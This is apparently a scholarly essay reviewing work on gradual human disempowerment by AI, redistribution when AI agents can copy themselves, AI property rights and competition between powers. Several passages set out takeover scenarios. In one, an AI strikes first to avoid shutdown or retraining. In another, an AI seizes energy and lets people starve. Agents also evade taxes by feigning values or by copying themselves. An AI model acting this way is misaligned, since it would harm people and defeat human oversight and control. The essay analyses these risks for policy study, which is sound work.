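Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could also lose their position without anyone fighting or plotting against them. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, and they give two explanations. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and the systems depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence is a large part of why the systems serve people, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

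If educating a child cost a government $100,000 and brought in $300,000 of extra tax over the child's working life, a ruler who cared only about revenue would pay for it. But if machines did all the work, the same education would bring in no extra tax, and the government would fund schools only because of voters, habit or kindness.

A dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or side with a crowd, and this limits what he can do to the families they come from. Automated police and surveillance would remove much of that limit. Citizens can also question officials, who use their own judgement when they apply a rule. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, people might keep the vote but be unable to follow what their government was doing.

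Culture also depends on people, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit would weaken if AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, because an idea could then thrive while harming every human who believed it. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

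Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can spread harm to each other as easily as they can keep each other in check. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to sway both politicians and public opinion. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and supports everyone from the proceeds, people have an income, but they depend on the government while it no longer depends on their work. Their loss of economic power thus leads to a loss of political power, which makes the economic power harder to recover.

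Such a loss could leave people rich but with dwindling influence, or it could leave them unable to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The step from comfort to destitution is the weakest part of the argument, because losing a reason to look after people does not create a reason to harm them. Rich countries, for example, support pensioners, who no longer work or fight. But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for them have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Machines would have neither of those personal reasons to support humans.

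*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects to the assumption, common to this scenario and several like it, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If millions lost their jobs, society might restrict the technology or fall into a crisis that slowed investment. Such interruptions would give people time to respond, though they wouldn't remove the incentive to automate once progress resumed.

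### What voters could do

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) defends markets and democracy against this pessimism. It argues that if AI displaced most workers, a majority of voters would demand redistribution to avoid starving. People who received enough money from the state would remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still produce what humans wanted, even if machines did the work.

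Goldstein and Salib also draw on selectorate theory, which explains policy by the number of supporters a leader needs. A dictator who depends on a few generals can buy their support with private favours, but a leader who needs half the electorate can't afford that many favours. The cheapest way for that leader to stay in power is to provide things everyone can use, such as roads or research. The argument doesn't depend on voters having jobs. If one private company owned all AI labour, Goldstein and Salib think it would be politically easy for voters to take over the company and share the gains.

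This would protect people by making property less secure. Someone with a vote but no shares would gain from the takeover, while someone who had invested their life savings in the company could lose them. The reply therefore supports the view that humans as a group would be provided for, but not that each person would keep what they own.

It also assumes that elections continue to decide who governs. Goldstein and Salib discuss a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich share their wealth because they fear a revolt. The poor know that the rich may break a promise to share once the danger passes, so the rich make the promise credible by giving them the vote. Suppose a revolt has a 40 percent chance of success, and a successful one would cost the rich half their wealth. They would give up as much as 20 percent of their wealth to avoid it. If automated police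 cut the chance of success to 1 percent, they would give up at most half a percent.

Goldstein and Salib accept that the risk of revolt could fall to zero, but they give reasons it might not. New weapons could become cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten a state. AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with the rulers they served, and if they were poor, they might want redistribution too. If Hanson is right that humans will be rich investors among poor uploads, humans would be the ones paying for that redistribution.

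Existing democracies have an advantage, since withdrawing the vote requires either broad consent or a coup. But coups have always needed willing soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues' point about automated force implies that future coups might not. The reply is much stronger if elected governments, courts and legislatures keep real control of automated police and armies than if a few officials could command them alone.

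### Oil states and Norway

*Rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, are the closest existing examples of governments that don't need their people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent. Such a government doesn't have to tax its citizens, so it has less reason to bargain with them, and it can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Goldstein and Salib think the rentier-state precedent doesn't fit. They cite the political economist Hazem Beblawi, who reserved the term for states whose rents come from abroad and are earned by only a few of their people. In the typical Gulf state, the government owns the oil and needs only a few people to extract and sell it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners to pay. If they refused, or threatened to stop production, it would lose revenue much as it does now when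 workers strike.

The comparison with a strike is doubtful. Striking miners have power because a government that seizes a mine still needs someone to dig. A government that seized a data centre could have agents run it, so the owners' refusal would matter only if they held something the government couldn't take, or if the police wouldn't carry out the order to seize it. Foreign customers don't seem essential to the danger either. It matters more whether anyone at home can cut off the money.

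Whether humans would keep what they own depends on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib complain that *Gradual Disempowerment* barely discusses this, and they distinguish several possibilities. A single dominant system owned by the government would most closely resemble oil in the Gulf states. A handful of competing companies would give a few owners some leverage, while cheap models that anyone could run would spread that leverage much more widely. If billions of agents owned themselves, the government would have to bargain with them, perhaps at the expense of humans.

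Norway shows that resource income doesn't have to destroy democracy. It has great oil wealth under largely public control, but its government remains highly responsive to voters. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax on their wages, so the government has never stopped needing them. The Gulf states had ruling families before they had oil, so oil money can't explain all of their politics. These examples suggest that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal, but they can't show whether even good institutions would last for generations if nobody's work was needed.

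### Property rights for AI agents

Hanson's advice against owning uploads raises the question of whether agents should own things themselves. Salib and Goldstein argue that they should, for the sake of human safety. They have in mind AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, which can plan strategically and are at least moderately powerful. Under present law, a company can switch off or retrain such a system at will, so the system has reason to strike first, and humans have reason to strike before it does. They represent this with the following invented payoffs:

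| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans stay peaceful | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would prefer the 3,000 that peace would bring.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably solve this, because humans would lose as much from it as the AI gained, and the AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each such trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

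They say in a footnote that parties who cared less about later gains would generally just need more trades, but this is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less to a party than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than attacking would gain. In this model, trading is better than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. With one trade a day, a party could value gains a year away about 20 percent less than gains today and still prefer to trade, but with one trade a year the difference would have to be under 0.06 percent. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, so an AI that expected humans to have nothing left to sell in a few years might attack now.

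Humans could sell land and other resources, but only once. After that, Salib and Goldstein say, the argument holds only if human work remains valuable to AI systems. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't use up chips. If energy were scarce instead, people would compete with the AI for it by staying alive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Even if AI systems did hire people, the pay might be too low to live on.

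There is evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. In all these cases both sides were human, and neither could expect to do entirely without the other's work.

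Avoiding war would not guarantee that humans keep their property. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both would accept any peaceful division that gave humans between 40 and 60 percent. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, humans could expect only 4 percent from a war and the AI side 76 percent. A peaceful settlement might then leave humans with anything from 4 to 24 percent, so humans who had owned half of everything could lose most of it in negotiations.

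Giving agents property rights would also create non-human owners, who could shrink the human share by saving faster than humans do. To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They add that ownership makes agents easier to govern, because a court can fine an agent that has money, while an agent that owns nothing and expects its owner to delete it has nothing to lose. The law could also let agents keep property only if they don't use it to become more dangerous.

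*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to their own weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, and to the hardware they need to exist. It argues, much as Hanson does, that agents would keep such a bargain because the law would protect them from each other as well as from humans. That gives agents a reason to want courts, but not necessarily courts that humans can use. And if the right to hardware were inalienable, a court could not take it as a penalty, which would weaken the threat of fines.

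*How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a more cautious option, which would place agents inside companies that have human owners. An owner might still let a productive agent use some of the company's assets for its own aims, as a kind of salary. The paper answers the objection that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment by pointing out that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and it leaves much of the remedy to politics. Human ownership would keep the wealth with humans, but these agents would have less of their own to lose than agents with full property rights.

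The case for letting AI agents own property is therefore strongest when they have their own aims and enough power to be dangerous, but still gain from trading with people. Giving property to agents with no such aims would reduce the human share without making people any safer. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives would also fail for an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and needed nothing from it, because that AI would have no reason to respect a contract.

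## Redistribution when claimants can be copied

People who have lost their wages and own no property could still live on transfers, and a rich enough economy could pay for these with a small share of its output. Suppose output is 100 and workers earn 60 of it. If output grows to 1,000 and wages vanish, giving people the same 60 takes 6 percent of output. Anthropic (2026) says in its Economic Policy Framework that the central challenge is sharing the gains from AI widely, not stimulating growth.

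A transfer that only kept workers at their old income would prevent poverty but do little about inequality. The owners' income would still rise from 40 to 940 after they paid for the transfer.

### How much growth can pay for

The economist Alex Tabarrok uses a stricter standard in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). He asks what it would take to give workers as much as they would have earned without AI. As a fraction of output, the transfer is

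s₀ × (output without AI ÷ output with AI) − s₁

where s₀ is the labour share without AI and s₁ is the labour share with it. He sets s₀ at 60 percent and growth without AI at 2 percent a year. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, output after ten years is more than twice what it would have been, and the labour share can fall to 28 percent before workers as a group lose anything. In his most disruptive case it falls to 22.9 percent, so workers need a transfer of 5.3 percent of output.

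Slow growth makes the problem much harder. In his pessimistic case, growth rises only to 2.1 percent and the labour share slips to 56.6 percent, yet workers still need 2.7 percent of output. If the labour share fell to 22.9 percent with growth that slow, they would need more than a third of output. They would also need more if wages disappeared faster. In an economy growing at 10 percent, replacing all wages would take 28 percent of output if they vanished over ten years and 13 percent if they vanished over twenty.

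*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, uses a more detailed model to trace three possible paths to 2030 and show which workers would lose. It attaches no probabilities to these paths. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Output is 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent. Total labour income rises by only 0.5 percent, while capital income rises by 81 percent. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, cites this result to support his argument that a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth just as much.

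Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff together earn 31 percent less, because their wages are lower and more than a fifth of their jobs have gone. Other workers gain nearly as much as this group loses, so total labor income changes little. Making up the group's loss would cost about 9 percent of output, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues say that transfers this large have no precedent as a response to new technology, and that past losers, such as regions hurt by Chinese imports, mostly went uncompensated.

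Tabarrok finds this too pessimistic. Over ten years, much of the adjustment would happen as accountants retired and young people trained as nurses instead. Governments have also found large sums quickly. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain spent roughly 5 percent of GDP to compensate slave owners after abolition. The British example fits poorly, because the money went to the owners and not to the people they had enslaved. It shows how much a government can pay people with influence, and workers may have less influence once nobody needs their work.

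He also suggests replacing taxes on wages with taxes on consumption. When the labour share is 45 percent, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves workers 55 cents, because owners pay that part of the new tax. The saving per dollar grows as the labour share falls, but there are fewer dollars to move. If the tax rate on wages is t and the labour share is s, abolishing the tax saves workers ts(1 − s) of output. At a tax rate of 30 percent, that is 7.4 percent of output when the labour share is 45 percent, and 0.3 percent when the labour share is 1 percent. The change could therefore help workers during a transition but not after full automation.

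The near-perfect balance in the extreme scenario also depends on how readily investors supply more capital. In the model, the supply of capital rises by about 3 percent when its rental price rises by 1 percent. If the supply rises by only 1 percent, output is 21.3 percent higher than without AI and the labour share is 41.2 percent. Labour income is then about 17 percent lower than without AI, and restoring it takes about 8 percent of output.

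### When every copy has a claim

These figures are manageable because the number of people who need support hardly changes. In Hanson's growth model, once machines do human work, output grows by 45 percent a year and the number of workers by 80 percent. These rates compound continuously, so output per worker falls by 35 percent a year and halves every two years. If a government divides a fixed fraction of output equally among everyone, including agents, each payment also halves every two years, as does the wage, because both are a constant fraction of output per worker. To keep each payment constant, the government would have to double its fraction every two years, from 6 percent of output to 96 percent after eight years. After ten years, output is 90 times as large and the human population only 16 percent larger, so if the government paid only humans, 6 percent of output would make each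 payment about 78 times as large as at the start.

The payments would also cause more copying. Suppose the world produces $1,000 trillion a year, roughly ten times what it does now, and shares 6 percent of it equally. Eight billion people would receive $7,500 each. If an agent costs $250 a year to run and has the same right to a grant, whoever makes one gains $7,250 a year before the agent does any work. Copying would remain profitable until there were 240 billion claimants and the grant had dropped to $250, which is less than a dollar a day. Doubling the fund would double the number of claimants and leave the grant at $250, just as more land in Malthus's argument leads to more peasants who are no better off.

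Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also conclude that equal payments would fall below human subsistence, towards the subsistence level of a digital mind. Paying according to benefit would be worse for humans. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a government that wanted to buy as much life as possible would spend nothing on people. Some digital minds might also run thousands of times faster than a brain, so a year of support could give them thousands of years of experience. And if owners routinely deleted old minds to make room for new ones, the minds facing deletion would have a strong claim to more time.

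Copying complicates redistribution only if agents have claims to resources. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious, and they argue that most popular theories of well-being would then give it a strong claim to resources. If agents could vote, they could also win payments without any moral case, because they would soon be a large majority and could rewrite the rules on transfers and property.

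Policies designed for human unemployment can fail badly when claimants can be copied. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies, partly on whether each would last across different scenarios. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title assesses 24 measures and recommends a strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people more the less they earn. With a guarantee of $20,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives $15,000, and someone who earns $40,000 receives nothing. This suits humans well because payments rise as wages fall. But an agent that earns $250 and spends it all on hardware would qualify for nearly the full $20,000.

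### Rules for who may claim

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. Any society with a welfare system would have to restrict this or go bankrupt. If we would accept such restrictions for ourselves, they argue, we may be entitled to impose similar ones on digital minds, which really could multiply that fast.

The table compares an equal grant with four other rules in an invented economy where a public fund pays out $1 million a year. Each of the 100 humans needs $5,000 a year to live, and each agent needs $100.

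| Rule | Number of agents | Grant to each human | Grant to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal grants, free copying | 9,900 | $100 | $100 |
| Parents endow their copies | 9,900 | $10,000 | $0, plus $100 from its endowment |
| Limit of 50 agents | 50 | $6,667 | $6,667 |
| One grant per lineage, all agents in one lineage | 9,900 | $9,901 | $1 |
| Grants to humans only | 9,900 | $10,000 | $0 |

All four rules keep humans well above subsistence. If agents matter morally, each rule also does them some wrong.

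An endowment requirement treats the copies fairly well. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a parent would have to set aside $2,000 to give a copy $100 a year. Would-be parents without savings, however, would lose a freedom that richer ones keep. The endowment might also be too small if energy became more expensive. And some parents would break the rule. The authorities would then have to either support the illegal copies, which would reward the parents, or let the copies run out of money because of an offence their parents committed.

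A limit on copying restricts everyone's freedom to reproduce. If the government sells permits, however, the rich keep that freedom. The limit's economic advantage is that it also keeps agents' pay above their running cost. But if life on $100 a year is worth living, the limit in the table prevents 9,850 worthwhile lives. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss. According to a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, nobody is worse off for never having existed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of the view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

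Giving one grant to each lineage removes the profit from copying, since a person who makes nine copies has to split the grant ten ways. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same rule for votes, to stop rich candidates from winning elections by duplicating themselves. Splitting grants is hard on members of large lineages, who each need as much as anyone else. This seems more acceptable for an upload like Hanson's contract lawyer, whose copies all remember agreeing to it, than for agents that a company copied without asking. The rule is also hard to apply to AI models, because owners could retrain a model slightly and register it as the founder of a new lineage.

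Paying only humans is the simplest rule but the hardest to defend. An emulation with the same thoughts and feelings as a person would get nothing because it runs on a chip. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. In defence of favouring humans, they note that states already give much more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and that most people approve of protecting minorities whose needs are expensive. The first argument may eventually stop favouring humans, because if we owe more to members of our own community, an AI colleague could have a better claim than a human stranger on another continent.

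They think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. If digital minds received 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent, someone who cared only about total welfare would consider almost nothing lost. Humans might still get more than 90 percent of the value they would get from having everything, because 0.01 percent of an astronomically rich economy is a great deal. In an economy 10,000 times as large as today's, it equals everything the world now produces. But in one only ten times as large, it equals a thousandth of today's output, and most people would starve. Humans would therefore need a much larger share at first.

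Such an agreement would also have to last after agents greatly outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating mostly agents that have good lives and want to uphold the agreement. They acknowledge that this resembles genetically engineering children to be loyal to their parents' arrangements, which many people would object to. Developers could avoid most of these problems by building workers with no feelings or interests, but nobody can tell which systems lack them.

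### What to tax, and how it could escape

A tax on copies, which Hanson raised for uploads, directly targets the copying that pushes pay down. If a copy costs $10,000 a year to run and the tax is $1,000, its pay settles at $11,000, and so does the pay of a person who competes with it. But owners can avoid most of the tax by running fewer, faster copies. Hanson estimates that doubling an upload's speed takes about twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's. An owner could therefore replace ten copies with one that works ten times as fast, for about the same running cost, and pay a tenth of the tax. A tax on computing capacity would close this loophole.

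Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would leave computing mostly untaxed at first, because a tax on chips or robots discourages people from building them. A consumption tax reaches everyone who spends, whether the money comes from wages, land or shares, and it doesn't penalize saving if the rate stays the same from year to year. Governments could extend their existing sales taxes to AI services that households buy and exempt those that businesses use in production. People could escape part of the tax by hiding purchases, or by having their own robots make at home what they used to buy.

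A consumption tax misses wealth that no human ever spends, such as the profits of companies that sell only to one another and reinvest everything. For that stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose harvesting AI-owned capital as a forester harvests a growing wood. Let K be the capital, and let G be the factor by which it would grow each year after the AI has spent what it wants on its own goals. If the government takes a fraction τ, people consume τGK and next year's capital is (1 − τ)GK. A higher τ gives people more now and less later. If people value each percentage gain in consumption equally, and give next year's well-being a weight of β relative to this year's, the best rate is

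τ = 1 − β

The best tax rate does not depend on the growth rate. Faster growth makes waiting more profitable, but it also makes people in the future richer, so they need the savings less, and under this assumption the two effects cancel. With β at 0.96, the government takes 4 percent of the capital each year, which slows growth from 20 percent to about 15 percent. If people care more about evening out consumption between poor and rich years, the best tax rate rises to about 11 percent and growth slows to about 7 percent.

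The model has a single representative human and gives the AI's welfare no weight, so it assumes the humans-only rule. If agents could also claim, and their numbers grew by more than 15 percent a year, each claimant would receive less every year even though the harvest was growing.

In a 2004 paper, Bostrom proposed taxing activity that has no value in itself and subsidizing the kinds of mind we value, so that they could compete with agents that care only about growth. In the earlier example of AI-run firms, a 10 percent tax on the profits of the firm that reinvested everything would remove its advantage over those that spent a tenth of their profits on things they cared about. But agents could avoid the tax by pretending to have other values. If agents that write poetry pay less tax, agents that care only about growth will write poetry too, and an inspector can't easily tell whether any of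 them enjoys it. Whoever decided which minds deserved a subsidy would also have enormous power.

Trammell and Patel, who expect capital to concentrate once it no longer needs labour, want a global tax that rises with the amount a person owns. Such a tax would slow growth more than it would today, because in an automated economy saving determines how fast output grows. It would also have to cover every country, since fast growth makes capital easier to move. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new money into the other. The second country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a return of 5 percent, but after a year at most at a return of 100 percent. Some capital could also move to international waters or space.

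Agents could also avoid the tax by copying themselves. Suppose it applies only to wealth above $10 million. An agent with $1 billion could make 99 copies, divide the money equally among all 100 and owe nothing. To prevent this, the tax would have to treat an agent and all its descendants as one taxpayer. Trammell and Patel note a related problem among humans. If governments permanently limited the gap between rich and poor, children from large families would no longer end up with much less than others, and the descendants of people with the highest birth rates would eventually make up most of the population. Agents could exploit the same limit within days, so a government limiting inequality among them would have to limit copying as well.

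Trammell and Patel also recommend heavier taxes on large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital do. But AI agents and charitable trusts can last indefinitely, so they would pay such a tax only if the law set a date for it.

Land can't move and doesn't shrink when a government taxes it, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5 percent of world income. They consider this too little to contain inequality. It would still pay for most of the 6 percent transfer that would replace lost wages in an economy ten times larger, if governments took nearly all the rent and could separate the value of land from the value of what people had built on it.

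### When a tax on capital lowers wages

Taxing capital can hurt the workers it is meant to help. If investors stop adding machines once the return falls too low, as Albrecht argues, a tax makes them stop sooner, which leaves each worker with fewer machines and a lower wage.

In the earlier example based on his argument, machines had to earn 33 percent of their price each year, and investors stopped at about ten machines per worker. Suppose the wage is then $50,000. A yearly tax of 2 percent of each machine's value raises the required return to 35 percent. Investors then stop at about six machines per worker, and the wage falls to about $42,400. The tax raises about $6,100 per worker, so even if workers received all of it, they would be about $1,500 a year worse off.

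The objection depends on machines making workers more productive. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, having fewer machines doesn't reduce wages, and if they crowd people out of scarce land or energy, having fewer raises wages. People who no longer earn anything have no wages to lose, though a tax that slowed growth would still reduce what the government could pay them later.

Some profits are also safe to tax while people still work. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the return that investors need from any profit above it, such as the extra profit of a monopoly. A government could take nearly all of this extra profit without reducing investment, if it could identify it. That is hard because a very high profit may come from a monopoly or may be the reward for a risk that ruined most of the companies that took it.

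### Owning shares before they are needed

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare redistribution proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that supports them. A basic income gives the least, because it depends on the state's continuing willingness and ability to tax. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on the public's behalf, receives dividends wherever a company moves and can vote as a shareholder. "Universal basic capital" gives the shares to citizens themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them. Under the proposal that gives people the most control, each citizen could shut down a particular set of machines, much as workers now can by going on strike.

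People could instead buy shares with a cash grant. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might buy the shares for them: many people would save too little, widely held capital may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't reach.

The timing matters because shares can work as insurance. If AI takes most jobs, the shares should become valuable just as wages disappear. They may be worth little if AI disappoints, but people will still have their wages. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend preparing with public funds, basic capital and companies' voluntary promises to share exceptional profits. They point out that, unlike taxes on ordinary returns, these measures don't discourage investment. A government that waited until AI had succeeded would have to pay much more for the same shares, or confiscate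 them.

A public fund's share of the economy can still shrink if the fund pays out too much. If capital earns 30 percent a year and private owners spend 2 percent of their wealth, a fund that also pays out 2 percent keeps its share. A fund that pays out 10 percent grows at 20 percent a year while private wealth grows at 28 percent, so its share halves in about 11 years. Its payments would still grow by 20 percent a year, which might matter more to the people living on them.

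Giving shares to everyone alive before agents multiply would also close the list of claimants. Later copies would have only what their makers gave them, as under the endowment rule, and could not dilute anyone else's holding. Human children would be in the same position, so those whose parents had sold or lost their shares would start with nothing. To support these children, the state would need to hold back some shares, and it would again have to decide whether a copy counts as somebody's child.

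## Whether a power that shares with humans must fall behind

A country that supports people whose work nobody needs has less left to invest than a rival that supports no one. Even a well-designed transfer might therefore weaken the government that pays it. The sixth premise of the Malthusian argument is that such a government must eventually stop sharing or lose out to rivals that never shared.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

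In his 2004 paper, Bostrom makes this argument about any local power, such as a state, that wants to preserve lives it values even when they are less productive.

1. Supporting those lives costs growth. The power could tax and subsidize its agents so that the valued kinds thrive, but it would then produce less than it could.

2. Selection continues between powers even if one of them has stopped it at home. Powers that maximize output outgrow those that don't.

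3. The slower powers become marginal, die out or abandon their policies. Where agents can copy themselves quickly, this could happen soon.

4. A power that sees this coming may cut back before any rival overtakes it, so the valued activities start to disappear at once.

A singleton that shares with humans need not fall behind, because it has no rivals. In *What is a Singleton*, Bostrom (2005) includes among a singleton's powers the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. It would therefore have to keep its own agents from evolving into a threat, perhaps by banning the most dangerous kinds.

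As an example of the second step, Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage for emulations would put the places that enacted it at a disadvantage. If most human-run governments were cautious about the first emulations, the new economy would grow in the few places that weren't, and he expects those places to dominate the world soon afterwards.

A minimum wage above the market wage prevents some profitable work, however, whereas a transfer need not prevent any. The cost of a transfer is the investment that the same money would have paid for. A country that spends a tenth of its income on its people does not fall behind a rival whose owners spend a tenth of theirs on palaces. The argument that sharing makes a country fall behind therefore applies only when a rival spends almost nothing on anyone.

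In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*, Assadi offers the rise of farming as a precedent. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread across the world although hardly anyone would have chosen the result. Modern states, by contrast, keep disadvantageous policies for decades. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests that technology now changes too quickly for selection to eliminate such policies, and that selection could catch up if technological progress slowed.

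### What sharing costs over 44 doublings

Two hypothetical powers illustrate how much ground a sharing power might lose. They start at equal size and together use as much energy as the world does today, about 2×10^13 watts. One reinvests all its output. The other gives 1 percent to its humans and reinvests the rest, so it grows at 99 percent of its rival's rate, or 9.9 percent a year if the rival grows by 10 percent.

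The Sun gives off 3.8×10^26 watts, which is about 44 doublings from today's use. By the time the rival has doubled 44 times, the sharing power's size relative to its rival is

2^(−0.01 × 44) = 0.74

The result is the same whether a doubling takes a month or a decade. The table shows what happens if the power gives its humans more, and how much of the Sun's output they receive at the end.

| Share of output given to humans | Size relative to rival | Humans' part of all energy |
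|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.42% |
| 4% | 0.30 | 0.91% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.45% |
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.04% |

A power that transfers 20 percent to its humans ends up tiny compared with its rival. Its humans get more in the early years than they would with a 1 percent transfer, but in the end they receive only about a tenth as much. Even so, their 0.04 percent share is over 8 billion times as much energy as the whole world uses now.

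The loss is smaller if there is less room to grow. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025) points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If growth stopped when the two powers used all of that sunlight, there would be room for only about 13 doublings. A power that gave away 20 percent would then end at about a sixth of its rival's size, and one that gave away 1 percent would end at 91 percent of its rival's size.

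These figures assume that the transfer grows with the economy. If the sharing power instead gives a fixed amount equal to 6 percent of its initial output, the transfer falls to about 3 percent of output after one doubling and to less than a hundredth of a percent after ten. The power ends up at 0.94 of its rival's size however many doublings follow, as if it had given away 6 percent of its capital at the start. A fixed transfer that began at 20 percent of output would leave it at 0.80.

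A power can therefore keep its people at a fixed standard of living with only a modest, one-off loss of relative size. The main exception is a necessity such as land, whose price may rise as fast as output, since the transfer to people would then have to rise too. Keeping people's share of the economy constant, however, makes the power fall further behind each time output doubles.

This weakens the fourth step of Bostrom's argument. A power that expected to end at 0.002 of its rival's size would have good reason to give its people less, and they might agree, because they would eventually receive more. But a small loss of relative size is a reason to give them nothing only if even a small loss is dangerous.

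### When being smaller is dangerous

Whether a power at 0.74 of its rival's size is safe from conquest depends on how many more resources attack takes than defence. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. A coalition with 5 percent of world output might likewise hold off one with 95 percent. But if only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the rest without being richer than they are.

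If a defender could hold out with a tenth of an attacker's resources, the powers in the table that gave 1 or 4 percent would be safe, but those that gave 10 or 20 percent would not. If defence were strong enough, several powers could each share with their people and ignore the others, so Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could do this is too strong. The smaller powers would still lose influence. *On Evolved Values*, a post on Hanson's blog, says that anyone may decline to compete but must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

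Assadi names three things that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence. It is hard to see what else could, so the chance that humanity fails to choose its future is at least the chance that all three are missing. If each has a 50 percent chance of appearing when the ones listed before it haven't, the chance that all three are missing is one in eight. For that to fall below one in a hundred, each would need a chance of nearly 80 percent.

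A small transfer could be much more dangerous if growth kept accelerating. Forethought considers an economy in which more output pays for more AI workers, who produce still more output, so that larger economies grow faster. Each country's output then follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting size and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. Let both powers start at 1, and let sharing reduce k by 1 percent. When the rival has grown 1,000-fold, the sharing power has grown only 91-fold. With ordinary exponential growth it would have grown 933-fold.

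Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much, and the formula assumes each country grows alone. If countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. Countries that are behind can also copy the leader's technology, which is much easier than inventing it. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow all the others only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It would also need more than half of world output, since otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

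That arithmetic could also favour people. If the powers that supported their people produced 60 percent of world output and refused to trade with the rest, accelerating growth would widen their lead, and transferring 1 percent to their people would hardly slow them.

### Treaties on a minimum transfer

If every power gave its people the same share, none would fall behind by doing so. States have agreed to costly limits before without a world government. Assadi's examples include the campaign against CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer) and a fishery in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s, the fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced these rules themselves.

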